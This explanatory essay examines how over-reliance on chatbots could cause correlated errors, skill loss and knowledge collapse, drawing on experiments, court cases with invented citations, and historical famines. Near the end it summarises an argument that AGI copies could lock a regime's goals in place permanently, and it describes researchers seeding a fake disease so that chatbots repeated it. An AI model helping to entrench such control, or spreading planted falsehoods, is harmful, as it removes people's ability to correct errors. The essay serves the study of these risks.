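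Personalised messages could still make people's errors line up, though, if a company gave each user different arguments for the same false conclusion. It is unclear how much more persuasive the tailoring would make the arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which AI messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation made little difference.

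Competition between providers helps errors cancel out only to the extent that their models differ. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families. If those figures applied to people who believed everything their chatbots told them, the errors of a large population using one family would cancel out only as much as those of about 1.9 independent people. Dividing the population equally among four families would raise that number to about 2.6. Kohli found a smaller benefit, with correlations averaging about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The three most similar pairs of models all came from different companies.

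Building models in different countries doesn't guarantee different errors. One of Kohli's three most similar pairs was a model from the French company Mistral and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. National differences may matter more for some subjects, such as politics, where the two models' answers could diverge because governments may influence what a chatbot is allowed to say. The models could also share errors about places that few training documents describe well.

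### Why a divided society is a different problem

Suppose a million people are split equally into two camps, and their errors correlate at 0.3 within a camp and −0.3 between camps. The average correlation across the whole population is practically zero, and by the formula these people are equivalent to 1.4 million independent ones, because the camps' errors cancel. But each camp acts on its own error rather than on the average of both camps' beliefs, and its members see agreement all around them.

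The formula therefore measures the danger of uniform error and can miss fragmentation entirely. Uniform error could cause a catastrophe if hardly anyone opposes a harmful decision, such as when every government approves the same harmful treatment. Fragmentation could cause one through conflict or paralysis. People might refuse to follow a common plan in an epidemic, or two nuclear powers might each believe that the other had attacked first. In the nuclear example, nearly everyone within each country could agree, while the two countries hold incompatible beliefs.

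*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* suggests another way people could lose common ground. It argues that when highly persuasive AI arguments are widespread but not reliably truthful, people lose some of their justification for beliefs they form through argument. Someone who understood this might reasonably doubt good arguments as well as bad ones, and people would find it harder to settle their disagreements through discussion.

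The remedies for these two problems can conflict. Encouraging people to use many different chatbots protects against uniform error but may make it harder for them to agree on basic facts. Evidence for one problem can also be evidence against the other. If chatbots are becoming more alike, their errors are more likely to be correlated, but people are less likely to form different beliefs, at least on the same question.

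### Measuring errors among users

Because people also have their own knowledge, the correlation between users' errors depends heavily on how much they trust chatbots, as well as on how correlated the models are. Suppose each person's belief is a weighted average of the same chatbot's answer and their own guess, that both are equally prone to error, and that people's own errors are independent. If everyone gives the chatbot a weight of 10%, the correlation between users' errors is only 0.01, and errors in a large population average out as much as they would among about 82 independent people. At a weight of 40%, the correlation is 0.31, and errors average out only as much as they would among just over three.

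It is also unrealistic to assume that people's own errors are independent, and AI can make errors less alike by correcting mistakes that people already share. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which medical trainees diagnosed lung cancer from scans. In the first, 336 trainees judged 30 scans each. Some had help from an AI system during a training workshop, some while they judged the scans, and others at both stages or neither. He, Li and colleagues then calculated how accurate committees of three trainees would be when deciding by majority vote.

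| AI help | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Without AI, shared errors lowered the committees' accuracy by about five percentage points. With AI help while judging, the loss was only about two points, even though everyone used the same system. With AI help only during training, the loss was more than six points, perhaps because trainees learned the same imperfect rules.

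This is encouraging, but the system wasn't a chatbot, and it was wrong on only five of the 30 scans. Trainees also knew it could be wrong, and those who had help only while judging rejected about two-thirds of its wrong answers. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may not be able to do that.

Spiro looked for signs that chatbots had influenced forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, using 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards what language models would have suggested, but no more than the forecasters' general movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The forecasts also came from early 2023, when few people can have relied on chatbots for long, and from Metaculus users, who are unusually skilled forecasters.

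A more direct test would randomly assign people to use no chatbot, the same chatbot or any chatbot they liked. Everyone would answer several hundred questions about health, politics and emergencies, and the researchers would compare how strongly people's errors correlated in each group. The researchers would also need to record the average error, to catch mistakes that correlation misses. To detect fragmentation, they would need to calculate correlations within and between political camps and countries.

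If the correlation rose from 0.1 without chatbots to 0.3 with them, a large population would be worth about three independent people instead of ten. If the correlation hardly changed, or fell as it did among the medical trainees who had help while judging, there would be much less reason to fear uniform error, even if every chatbot made the same mistakes.

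## Does reliance wear away the ability to check?

Even if every chatbot makes the same mistake, someone who can still work out the answer unaided may notice it. The fifth assumption, that nobody corrects the errors in time, depends partly on whether people keep their own skills and can still consult websites, books and colleagues instead. Cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, does no harm in itself. Many people stopped memorising telephone numbers when they got a mobile phone, and few have suffered for it. Offloading becomes dangerous when people also stop practising the skills they need to check the tool's answers.

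### A quarter of an hour with an assistant

The largest set of experiments on this comes from Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues, who recruited 1,222 people in the United States for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In each of three experiments, they randomly assigned some participants to work with an AI assistant, GPT-5, and others to work alone. The assistant already had the problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After five to 12 problems, the researchers took the assistant away and gave everyone the same three additional problems. Each session lasted about 15 minutes.

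| Task | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, after a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 of a standard deviation. The second result is the most trustworthy. In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a threshold people with AI could meet without knowing any maths. They lost 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, which probably made the controls look better than they were. For the second experiment, they used a pretest without AI and lost about an eighth of each group. The gap in solve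 rates shrank to six percentage points, or one fewer problem for every five or six people, and the difference in how often the groups skipped problems could have been due to chance.

It is also unclear what the participants lost, since adults don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The controls had just practised on 11 problems, while people who copied the answers had not, so missed practice may explain some of the gap. Some participants may also have been annoyed to lose the assistant, and nobody's pay depended on getting answers right. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and didn't follow up, so the effect might have disappeared by that evening.

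Other experiments lasted longer or involved harder skills. According to *The enrichment paradox* (2026), students who used GPT-4 freely for four 90-minute sessions scored 17% lower in exams without it. Bastani and colleagues' experiment also included a tutor that gave hints and withheld answers. *The enrichment paradox* reports that the tutor eliminated the harm, while *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) says the tutor largely eliminated it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a randomised study of 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help averaged about 50% in a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it.

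Everyday results can hide such a gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles scored systematically higher with AI than they did afterwards on their own. A manager who sees only the assisted work would have no reason to suspect the difference.

But AI can also help people learn a skill. In the lung-scan experiment by He, Li and colleagues, trainees who had AI help only during a workshop later did slightly better on their own than trainees who never had it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later examinations, though it looked back at the work of only six doctors. Whether AI builds a skill or replaces it may depend less on the software than on whether people use it to learn, as the workshop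 trainees did, or mostly to get an answer, as someone with a deadline does.

### Doctors who found fewer growths

The best-known evidence from professional practice concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

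*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

Spotting adenomas unaided is much closer than doing fractions to the skill that matters here, because a doctor who can't do it can't tell when the AI has missed one. But the study wasn't randomised, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. An earlier randomised trial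 hadn't found that this kind of AI improved detection, which makes it harder to see why doctors would have come to depend on it. The fall is a good reason to run a better study, but it is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose.

*The enrichment paradox* uses this fall, the exam results and two other cases, on satellite navigation and airline pilots, to estimate how fast skills decay. By its estimates, exam knowledge fades fastest, about 25 times as fast as pilots' skills, which fade slowest. But each rate comes from fitting a curve to a single observed decline, so it can't show whether the loss would continue for years or level off after a few months.

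### Why a survey can't show the cause

*When AI performs, what remains?* describes a survey by Gerlich in which 666 people answered questions about their use of AI and their critical thinking. Frequent users had lower critical-thinking scores, and a statistical analysis linked this to cognitive offloading, or leaving mental work to a tool. The survey measured everything at about the same time, so it can't show whether the frequent use or the lower scores came first. People who already dislike working things out may use AI more.

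Suppose AI has no effect on thinking. Half the population enjoys reasoning and scores 70 on a test, while the other half doesn't and scores 50. If 20% of the first half and 80% of the second half use AI often, frequent users will average 54 and everyone else 66. A survey would show a 12-point gap that AI didn't cause. Adding offloading to the analysis wouldn't fix this, because people who dislike reasoning presumably offload more too.

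In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people with access to the assistant who said they used it mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who used it for hints or clarifications and 89% for those who said they hadn't used it. The 24-percentage-point gap between the first and last groups is a poor estimate of AI's effect, since it is four times the gap between the randomly assigned groups. The people who chose not to use the assistant also beat the controls, who had no access to it and solved 77%. AI can hardly explain that difference, because neither group used it. The non-users were probably keener or more able, even though the short pretest found no significant difference.

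### Taking over the conclusion

Someone who asks a chatbot to calculate mortgage payments has offloaded some arithmetic, but someone who asks it whether to buy or rent, and accepts the answer, may have offloaded a belief. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* sets three conditions for belief offloading. The person must hold the belief at least partly because of an AI system's output, must reason from it or act on it, and must keep doing so over time and in other situations. For example, the person might buy a flat and, five years later, tell a friend that renting is a waste of money.

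People can meet all three conditions and still feel that they made up their own minds, because the conditions concern where the belief came from. This makes checking harder. A borrower who delegated the arithmetic can redo it, but one who adopted the conclusion may never have known the reasons for it, and so can't tell whether a new fact, such as a doubling of interest rates, should change it.

The account is conceptual, and nobody has yet used it to measure how common belief offloading is. People took beliefs from others long before chatbots. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer have never read a study on it, and this does little harm while doctors and researchers still know the evidence. It becomes dangerous when those experts offload their beliefs too. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable answers weaken people's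 incentive to understand, and that if enough people respond this way, society as a whole produces less understanding.

### How a society could stop learning

In 2024 Peterson called one version of this problem knowledge collapse. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition of it as a progressive narrowing of "the set of information available to humans". *Doom Researching* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the loop between language models and their users, which favours whatever is typical in the training data. Unusual ideas may still be available in libraries, but fewer people come across them.

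Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the same term for a loss caused by falling effort. Their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, concerns agentic AI that gives each person advice about their own situation. In the model, good decisions require both general and specific knowledge, and specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how a disease works and specific knowledge of her patient.

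When the doctor works through a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also adds slightly to what medicine knows. She does it for the patient, since her own contribution to medicine is too small to affect her. Let X be the precision of general knowledge, which is high when society understands the disease well. It changes by the rule

1 / X(t+1) = 1 / (X(t) + λ I e(t)) + Σ²

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes from one period to the next. Because the world changes, X falls without new effort. If a virus mutates, for example, some of what doctors knew about it no longer applies.

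Effort rises with general knowledge, X, which makes studying a case more rewarding. It falls as the AI's advice becomes more accurate (higher τ), because studying is then less necessary. Accurate advice therefore creates a feedback loop in which less effort reduces general knowledge, and less general knowledge makes effort even less worthwhile.

Whether the loop ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by an elasticity, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward falls by 1%, and the critical value is 4.

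| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any fixed level | Settles above zero, but lower the more accurate the advice |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Settles at a high level or falls to zero, depending on where it starts |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Falls to zero from any starting point |

People can still benefit from AI in the first two rows. As advice improves from a low level, it may help decisions more than the loss of general knowledge harms them. Beyond some level of accuracy, further improvement leaves people worse off in the long run. This happens even when the elasticity is below 4, because knowledge falls towards zero as accuracy grows without limit.

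An elasticity of 4 means that if the reward for effort halved, people would make only a sixteenth of the effort. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure the elasticity, though their conclusions depend on it. It is probably lower for doctors and engineers, who have licences to keep and may face lawsuits, than for hobbyist programmers, whose effort nobody monitors. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory training also makes effort less elastic.

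Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge, citing AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The working paper partly answers this in an extension where AI makes discoveries. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still lowers it. However, that result assumes a fixed rate of AI discovery, and in practice the rate might rise as the advice improves.

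Some evidence supports the first step in the loop. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. A programmer who wants to check a chatbot's answer therefore has fewer recent discussions to check it against. But people may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company documents. They would then be learning as much as before, though others would find it harder to see what they learned.

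### Why going back may not restore what was lost

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. If knowledge behaves like this, a society could return to its old level of AI use without regaining its old level of knowledge.

A simpler model than Acemoglu and colleagues' makes this easier to follow. Let K be a society's knowledge on a scale from 0 to 100, and u the share of learning that AI use displaces. Each year the society loses a tenth of its knowledge and learns something new:

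K next year = 0.9 K + (1 − u) × K² × (100 − K) ÷ 16,000

Learning is slow when knowledge (K) is low, because there are few people to learn from, and slow again near 100, because there is little left to learn. Without AI, knowledge settles at 80 if it starts above 20 and dies out if it starts below 20. When AI displaces 20% of learning, knowledge settles at about 72, and the tipping point rises from 20 to about 28. When AI displaces 60%, knowledge falls towards zero wherever it starts.

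Now suppose that a society at 72 moves from 20% to 60%, and later changes its mind.

| Years at 60% | Knowledge left | If AI use returns to 20% | If people stop using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 39 | Recovers to 72 | Recovers to 80 |
| 25 | 24 | Keeps falling | Recovers to 80 |
| 30 | 18 | Keeps falling | Keeps falling |

After 25 years, going back to the old level of use isn't enough, because too few knowledgeable people remain to replace what the society forgets. A complete break of about seven years would lift knowledge above 28, after which people could safely return to 20%. After 30 years, even a complete break would be too late. The numbers are invented, but the policy Acemoglu and colleagues derive for the second row of their table has the same form. It starts, where necessary, with a period without AI advice, and then permanently limits the advice's accuracy. It works only if knowledge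 is still above the tipping point that applies without AI.

Hysteresis is far from inevitable. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, it requires an elasticity above 4. Below that, any remaining general knowledge eventually grows back once AI returns to its old accuracy. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) models human cognitive capacity, the quality of shared data and the capability of AI models. Each supports the next, but reliance on AI directly weakens human capacity and fills the data with AI output. The paper describes three outcomes: growth in all three variables, a fragile balance, and decline to a state with little diversity. It also describes a threshold of reliance at which the favourable state becomes unstable.

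Wu and colleagues' printed equations don't contain a tipping point. For any fixed level of reliance above zero, the equations are linear and have a single equilibrium, which is always stable. With simple values for the constants, human capacity settles at (1 − u)/u, where u is reliance. Capacity is 4 when reliance is 20%, falls to 0.25 at 80%, and climbs back to 4 if reliance returns to 20%. The model, which they call minimal and conceptual, therefore describes a loss that people could reverse by relying less on AI.

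### Writing, calculators and search engines

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. People did come to memorise less, but writing also let them compare documents and build on the work of strangers. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the many similar alarms about technologies such as printing, telephones and the internet should make people more sceptical of the latest one. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) observe that external aids have often led people to reorganise and specialise their mental work. Search engines, for instance, made it less useful to remember facts and more useful to judge sources.

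Calculators are a helpful comparison because they replaced a form of reasoning. Few people can now find a square root by hand, but this hardly matters because calculators almost never get one wrong. People are more likely to press the wrong key, and a rough estimate will usually catch that. Someone who knows that 49 × 21 is about 1,000 won't accept 10,290. Chatbots make more mistakes than calculators, and a rough estimate is much less help in checking a diagnosis or a legal argument. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that generative AI also produces explanations and weighs evidence, so it can take over the judging that earlier tools left to people. History therefore gives good reason to expect people to develop new skills, but less reason to expect those skills to include checking.

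People can also relearn a lost skill if somebody can still teach it. Suppose 10,000 people in a country can assess a drug without AI, and decades later only 100 can. If each of them, and each person they train, teaches one new person every two years, the country will be back at 10,000 in about 13 years. Starting from ten people would take 20 years. If nobody is left, people would have to work from old textbooks and records, or ask another country. In the model with K, a society stuck at 18 could likewise escape by bringing in enough knowledge from outside.

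Acemoglu and colleagues' model leaves out much of this. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts with no overlap between generations, so nobody who learned before AI remains to teach those who came later. Records and teachers make a permanent loss much harder to imagine. They help less in an emergency, since a country can't spend 13 years retraining its experts during a pandemic.

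People can also keep learning while using AI. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a population that can learn from an AI system, which itself learns from the population. Easy copying brought no lasting benefit by itself, but the population did better when people whose copied answers failed then worked out the problem themselves. To do this, people have to notice the failure, and they often can't when nobody tells them the right answer.

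### Trials with a recovery test

The experiments on individuals are too short to show lasting loss, and the colonoscopy study can't separate lost skill from other changes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a design that would address both problems. Researchers would introduce an AI checking tool to different teams in random order until every team had it, and regularly test what each team could detect without it. They would also randomly assign some teams extra training, to see whether the training made up for lost practice. If teams practised less but still detected just as much without the tool, the fear of lost skill would be mistaken, at least for that task.

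The tests should include wrong answers from the AI as well as ordinary problems. A doctor might become slower at reaching a diagnosis alone but better at recognising a bad one, and only the second skill is needed to catch the AI's mistakes. The trial would have to last several years and include beginners, because someone who has always had AI may never acquire a skill that would only weaken in an experienced colleague.

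For the models of society, researchers need to know how much effort people withdraw as AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing places that adopt AI at different times, and counting people who contribute less to public knowledge separately from those who stop contributing. They also identify a prediction that could disprove the theory, which is that the AI's own advice should eventually get worse in a field where knowledge is collapsing. If the advice stays good for long enough, the feedback loop isn't working as the model says.

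At the end of a trial, researchers should take the AI away and keep testing the participants. Suppose people who never had it score 80, and people who used it for three years score 65 on the first day without it. If they are back at 80 within a week, they mostly needed to get used to working alone. If they take three months, while newcomers need two years to reach that score, they were out of practice but had kept much of the skill. If they also need two years, the skill was gone, and a society would have to start retraining people well before it needed them to work without the AI.

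## Could the errors reach decisions that cannot be undone?

A false belief does damage only when somebody acts on it. The fourth assumption was that chatbots' errors reach decisions with catastrophic stakes, and the sixth was that nobody can undo the result. Researchers have studied these two assumptions less than the others. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to a chatbot's mistake, so the closest evidence comes from small errors that got into medical journals, courts and government reports, and from much larger errors that killed millions of people before chatbots existed.

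### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly gave people sore, discoloured eyelids after too much screen time. They wanted to see whether chatbots would repeat the claim. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how they published two blog posts and uploaded two reports to a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review. The lead author's name meant "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one report stated that it was entirely made up.

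By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some users who asked only about discoloured eyelids got similar answers.

The disease then reached the medical literature. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 Indian patients with dark circles around their eyes and described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition. The peer-reviewed journal Cureus published the study that November and retracted it 16 months later, after Nature contacted the journal, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. In its notice, *Retraction* (2026), the journal cited three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and noted that the three doctors disagreed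 with the decision. The preprint server withdrew one of the fake reports, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), 23 months after posting it.

Neither the reviewers nor the editors caught the error, and it was corrected only after another publication enquired about it. It's less clear that a chatbot caused it. The doctors may have found the fake report through a search engine, or copied the reference from somewhere else. The sentence was a passing remark that didn't affect the study's measurements.

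A similar remark about a drug dose would matter more. AI is now used in much scientific writing. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, cites estimates that AI assisted the writing of up to 22% of published work in computer science and about 9% in mathematics in September 2024. Those figures include people who only wanted help with their English, so they are weak evidence of how many errors get through.

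### Courts that relied on invented cases

Courts provide better evidence, because anyone can look up whether a case exists and the losing side has a strong reason to do so. Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence for murder in the US state of Georgia. When she asked for a new trial, the prosecutor responded with a brief that cited cases that did not exist. The prosecutor also drafted most of the trial court's order denying her request, according to the state Supreme Court's opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026).

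The problem came out on appeal. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the chief justice told the prosecutor at the hearing that at least five of the cases didn't exist and at least five more didn't support her argument. The court cancelled the order, sent the case back and barred her from appearing before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026).

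Two US federal judges have also issued orders containing AI errors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that their staff had used generative AI, and that the orders misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. One order had paused a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities, according to MeriTalk. Parties to the lawsuits pointed out the errors and both judges withdrew their rulings, the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports. One judge now requires a second, independent review, with every cited case printed and attached, and the other has banned his clerks and interns from drafting with AI.

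Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material AI has invented. It listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,398 in early May 2026. The vendor Vaquill reports 2,184 for 10 October. The count grew by about five cases a day in both periods, so the problem is large but its growth is no longer speeding up.

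Of the 50 latest decisions in the May copy, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. Only three concerned a judge or arbitrator. One was Payne's case. In another, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. The third, an Indian tribunal's order, is still in dispute. Most of the errors in the database therefore reached a court but not its decision. But the database contains only errors that somebody caught, so an invented case that fooled both sides and the judge would not be in it.

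Government reports have had the same problem. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for an Australian government report on welfare penalties. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that it cited works that didn't exist.

Most of the people who caught these errors came from outside the office that made them, and several had something to gain by looking. The errors were also unusually easy to prove. Finding out that a case doesn't exist takes a few minutes, but an expert might need days to show that a real study doesn't support the conclusion a chatbot drew from it.

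### When there is no time for an appeal

Courts expect to make mistakes and give people months to challenge them. People have much less time to challenge many other decisions. Suppose that, for every kind of decision, people discover half of the remaining errors every 60 days.

| Decision | Time before it takes irreversible effect | Errors nobody has caught by then |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling open to appeal | One year | 1.5% |
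| First response to an epidemic | Two weeks | 85% |
| Response to a missile warning | Ten minutes | 99.99% |

People check urgent decisions faster, and armed forces don't use chatbots to find out whether missiles are coming. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He needed only a few minutes because he already had beliefs he could compare with the system's report.

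A chatbot's error may be most likely to influence an urgent decision through those background beliefs. An officer who had spent years learning about a rival's strategy from a chatbot might have the wrong idea of what a real attack looks like, and would have no time to correct it when the alarm sounded. This is conjecture, since nobody has published evidence on how much officers in such posts rely on chatbots.

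### The feedback that institutions depend on

A slower decision can still end badly if the people who made it don't learn of its effects. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft led from the University of Toronto, treats government as a loop with three stages. People first tell institutions what they want and know, by voting, complaining or going to court. Officials and judges then weigh this and decide. Finally, they explain their decisions, so people can challenge them and know what to ask for next. The draft argues that AI can weaken every stage, even if each chatbot works as its makers intended.

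At the first stage, officials tend to read a well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows and cares about the subject. That sign disappears once a chatbot can write the letter. An agency that receives 10,000 fluent objections to a new road can't tell how strongly anyone feels, even if all 10,000 come from real people. The number of letters is also a problem. After the 2020 US election, activists without modern chatbots sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections. If an office can read 100 letters a day and 120 arrive, after a year each new letter will wait 73 days.

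At the second stage, it becomes harder to find out why an institution made a decision. Lawyers can cross-examine an official under oath, but the reasons a chatbot gives may not match the process that produced its answer. A caseworker handles hundreds of cases, while an AI system can handle millions, too many for anyone to review one by one.

The last stage depends on people seeing the same thing. If a chatbot tells a million people the same falsehood in private, its rivals may never know, whereas a newspaper's rivals can read what it prints and point out falsehoods. The court cases are reassuring partly because briefs and rulings are public, unlike most conversations with chatbots.

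Institutions can adapt. Agencies can use AI to sort the letters they receive, though whoever designs the sorting then influences who gets heard. They can also ask people to vote on short statements instead of sending letters, or consult randomly chosen panels, which are much harder to flood. The draft's examples illustrate its argument but don't measure how much feedback has deteriorated, and some show errors being corrected. In March 2022, in the first weeks of the invasion, a fake video of Ukraine's president calling for surrender took up officials' time, but they quickly exposed it.

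### False harvests in China

The worst famine on record followed a breakdown of this kind. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced Chinese farmers into huge communes and promised record harvests. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for that year, but the true figure was about 200 million. It then took grain from the farmers based on such reports. Taking a quarter of the reported harvest would have meant taking almost half of the real one. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 55 million, and many are close to 30 million. They differ because the records are poor and because researchers disagree about how many people would have died anyway.

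The economist Amartya Sen argues that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report that people are starving, and the next election gives the government a reason to act. China had neither safeguard, and Sen notes that at the height of the famine the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. Critics have suggested exceptions to Sen's claim, including Bihar in India in 1966–67 and Niger in 2005.

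Bixonimania and the court cases fit Sen's argument well, since journalists and opponents who were free to complain got the errors corrected. Sen also recognises the argument's limits. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher everyday death rate led to as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had caused in total. India's free press did much less about those deaths. Newspapers are good at exposing sudden disasters, but they might do badly at exposing a chatbot whose slightly wrong medical advice shortened many lives by a few months.

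The famine also had causes other than false beliefs. Officials who reported shortages risked punishment. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the policy, and Mao dismissed him and began a purge. The next month the government cut its estimate of the 1958 harvest to 250 million tonnes, yet it continued to take far too much grain. Historians disagree about how much Mao knew, and the more he knew, the weaker the famine is as an example of harm caused by false beliefs.

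The famine also ended. The government began importing grain and taking less from farmers in 1961, and the population was growing again by 1962. Even the highest estimate of the death toll is about one in 12 of China's people, which is horrifying but nowhere near extinction.

### Lysenko and Soviet biology

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and claimed that plants pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Stalin backed him, and in 1948 the state effectively banned genetics. Many biologists lost their posts. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading expert on crop plants, had died in prison in 1943.

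The error also spread to China. During the Great Leap Forward, officials made farmers sow seeds much too close together, partly because of Lysenko's theory that plants of the same species don't compete. Nobody can say how many deaths the close planting caused, because the government was seizing grain at the same time.

When Lysenko lost power in the mid-1960s, people who knew genetics were still there to teach it. Biologists in other countries had continued to study it, and Soviet physicists had sheltered some geneticists in their own institutes, where Lysenko had little influence.

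The two cases show that a society can act on false beliefs for years and that millions can die because of it. They are much weaker evidence about over-trust. Many Chinese villagers and Soviet biologists knew the truth and were afraid to say it, whereas people who trust a chatbot too much don't know they are wrong. Once they find out, they can usually change their minds without risking prison. But over-trust could leave few people who know the truth, whereas a government has to work constantly to silence those who do.

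### How a catastrophe could become permanent

Even a brief error could be irreversible if it led to human extinction. A government might, for example, follow bad advice and release an engineered virus that it believed was harmless. But Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a disaster could be terrible without causing extinction. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why attempts to stop the disaster, survive it and adapt to it would all fail.

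A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million people, far more than were alive when farming began. If their numbers then grew by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 460 years. Civilisation might still not recover, since the survivors might face a ruined climate or lack the skills to run a power station. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery requires only enough capacity for a viable future, not the rebuilding of today's institutions or technologies.

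A political regime could also make an error permanent by protecting it. Regimes fall because leaders die, officials disobey or later generations want something different. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, could prevent this. An AGI's makers could store its goals exactly, make many copies of it and use loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and officials. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military power stood behind a regime built this way, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

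Storing a record exactly is the easy part. Suppose a regime keeps five copies of a digital record, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an error at any given point, and every year it corrects each copy to match the majority. An error would survive only if at least three copies failed at the same point in the same year. If errors are independent, this would happen at any given point about once in 100 million years.

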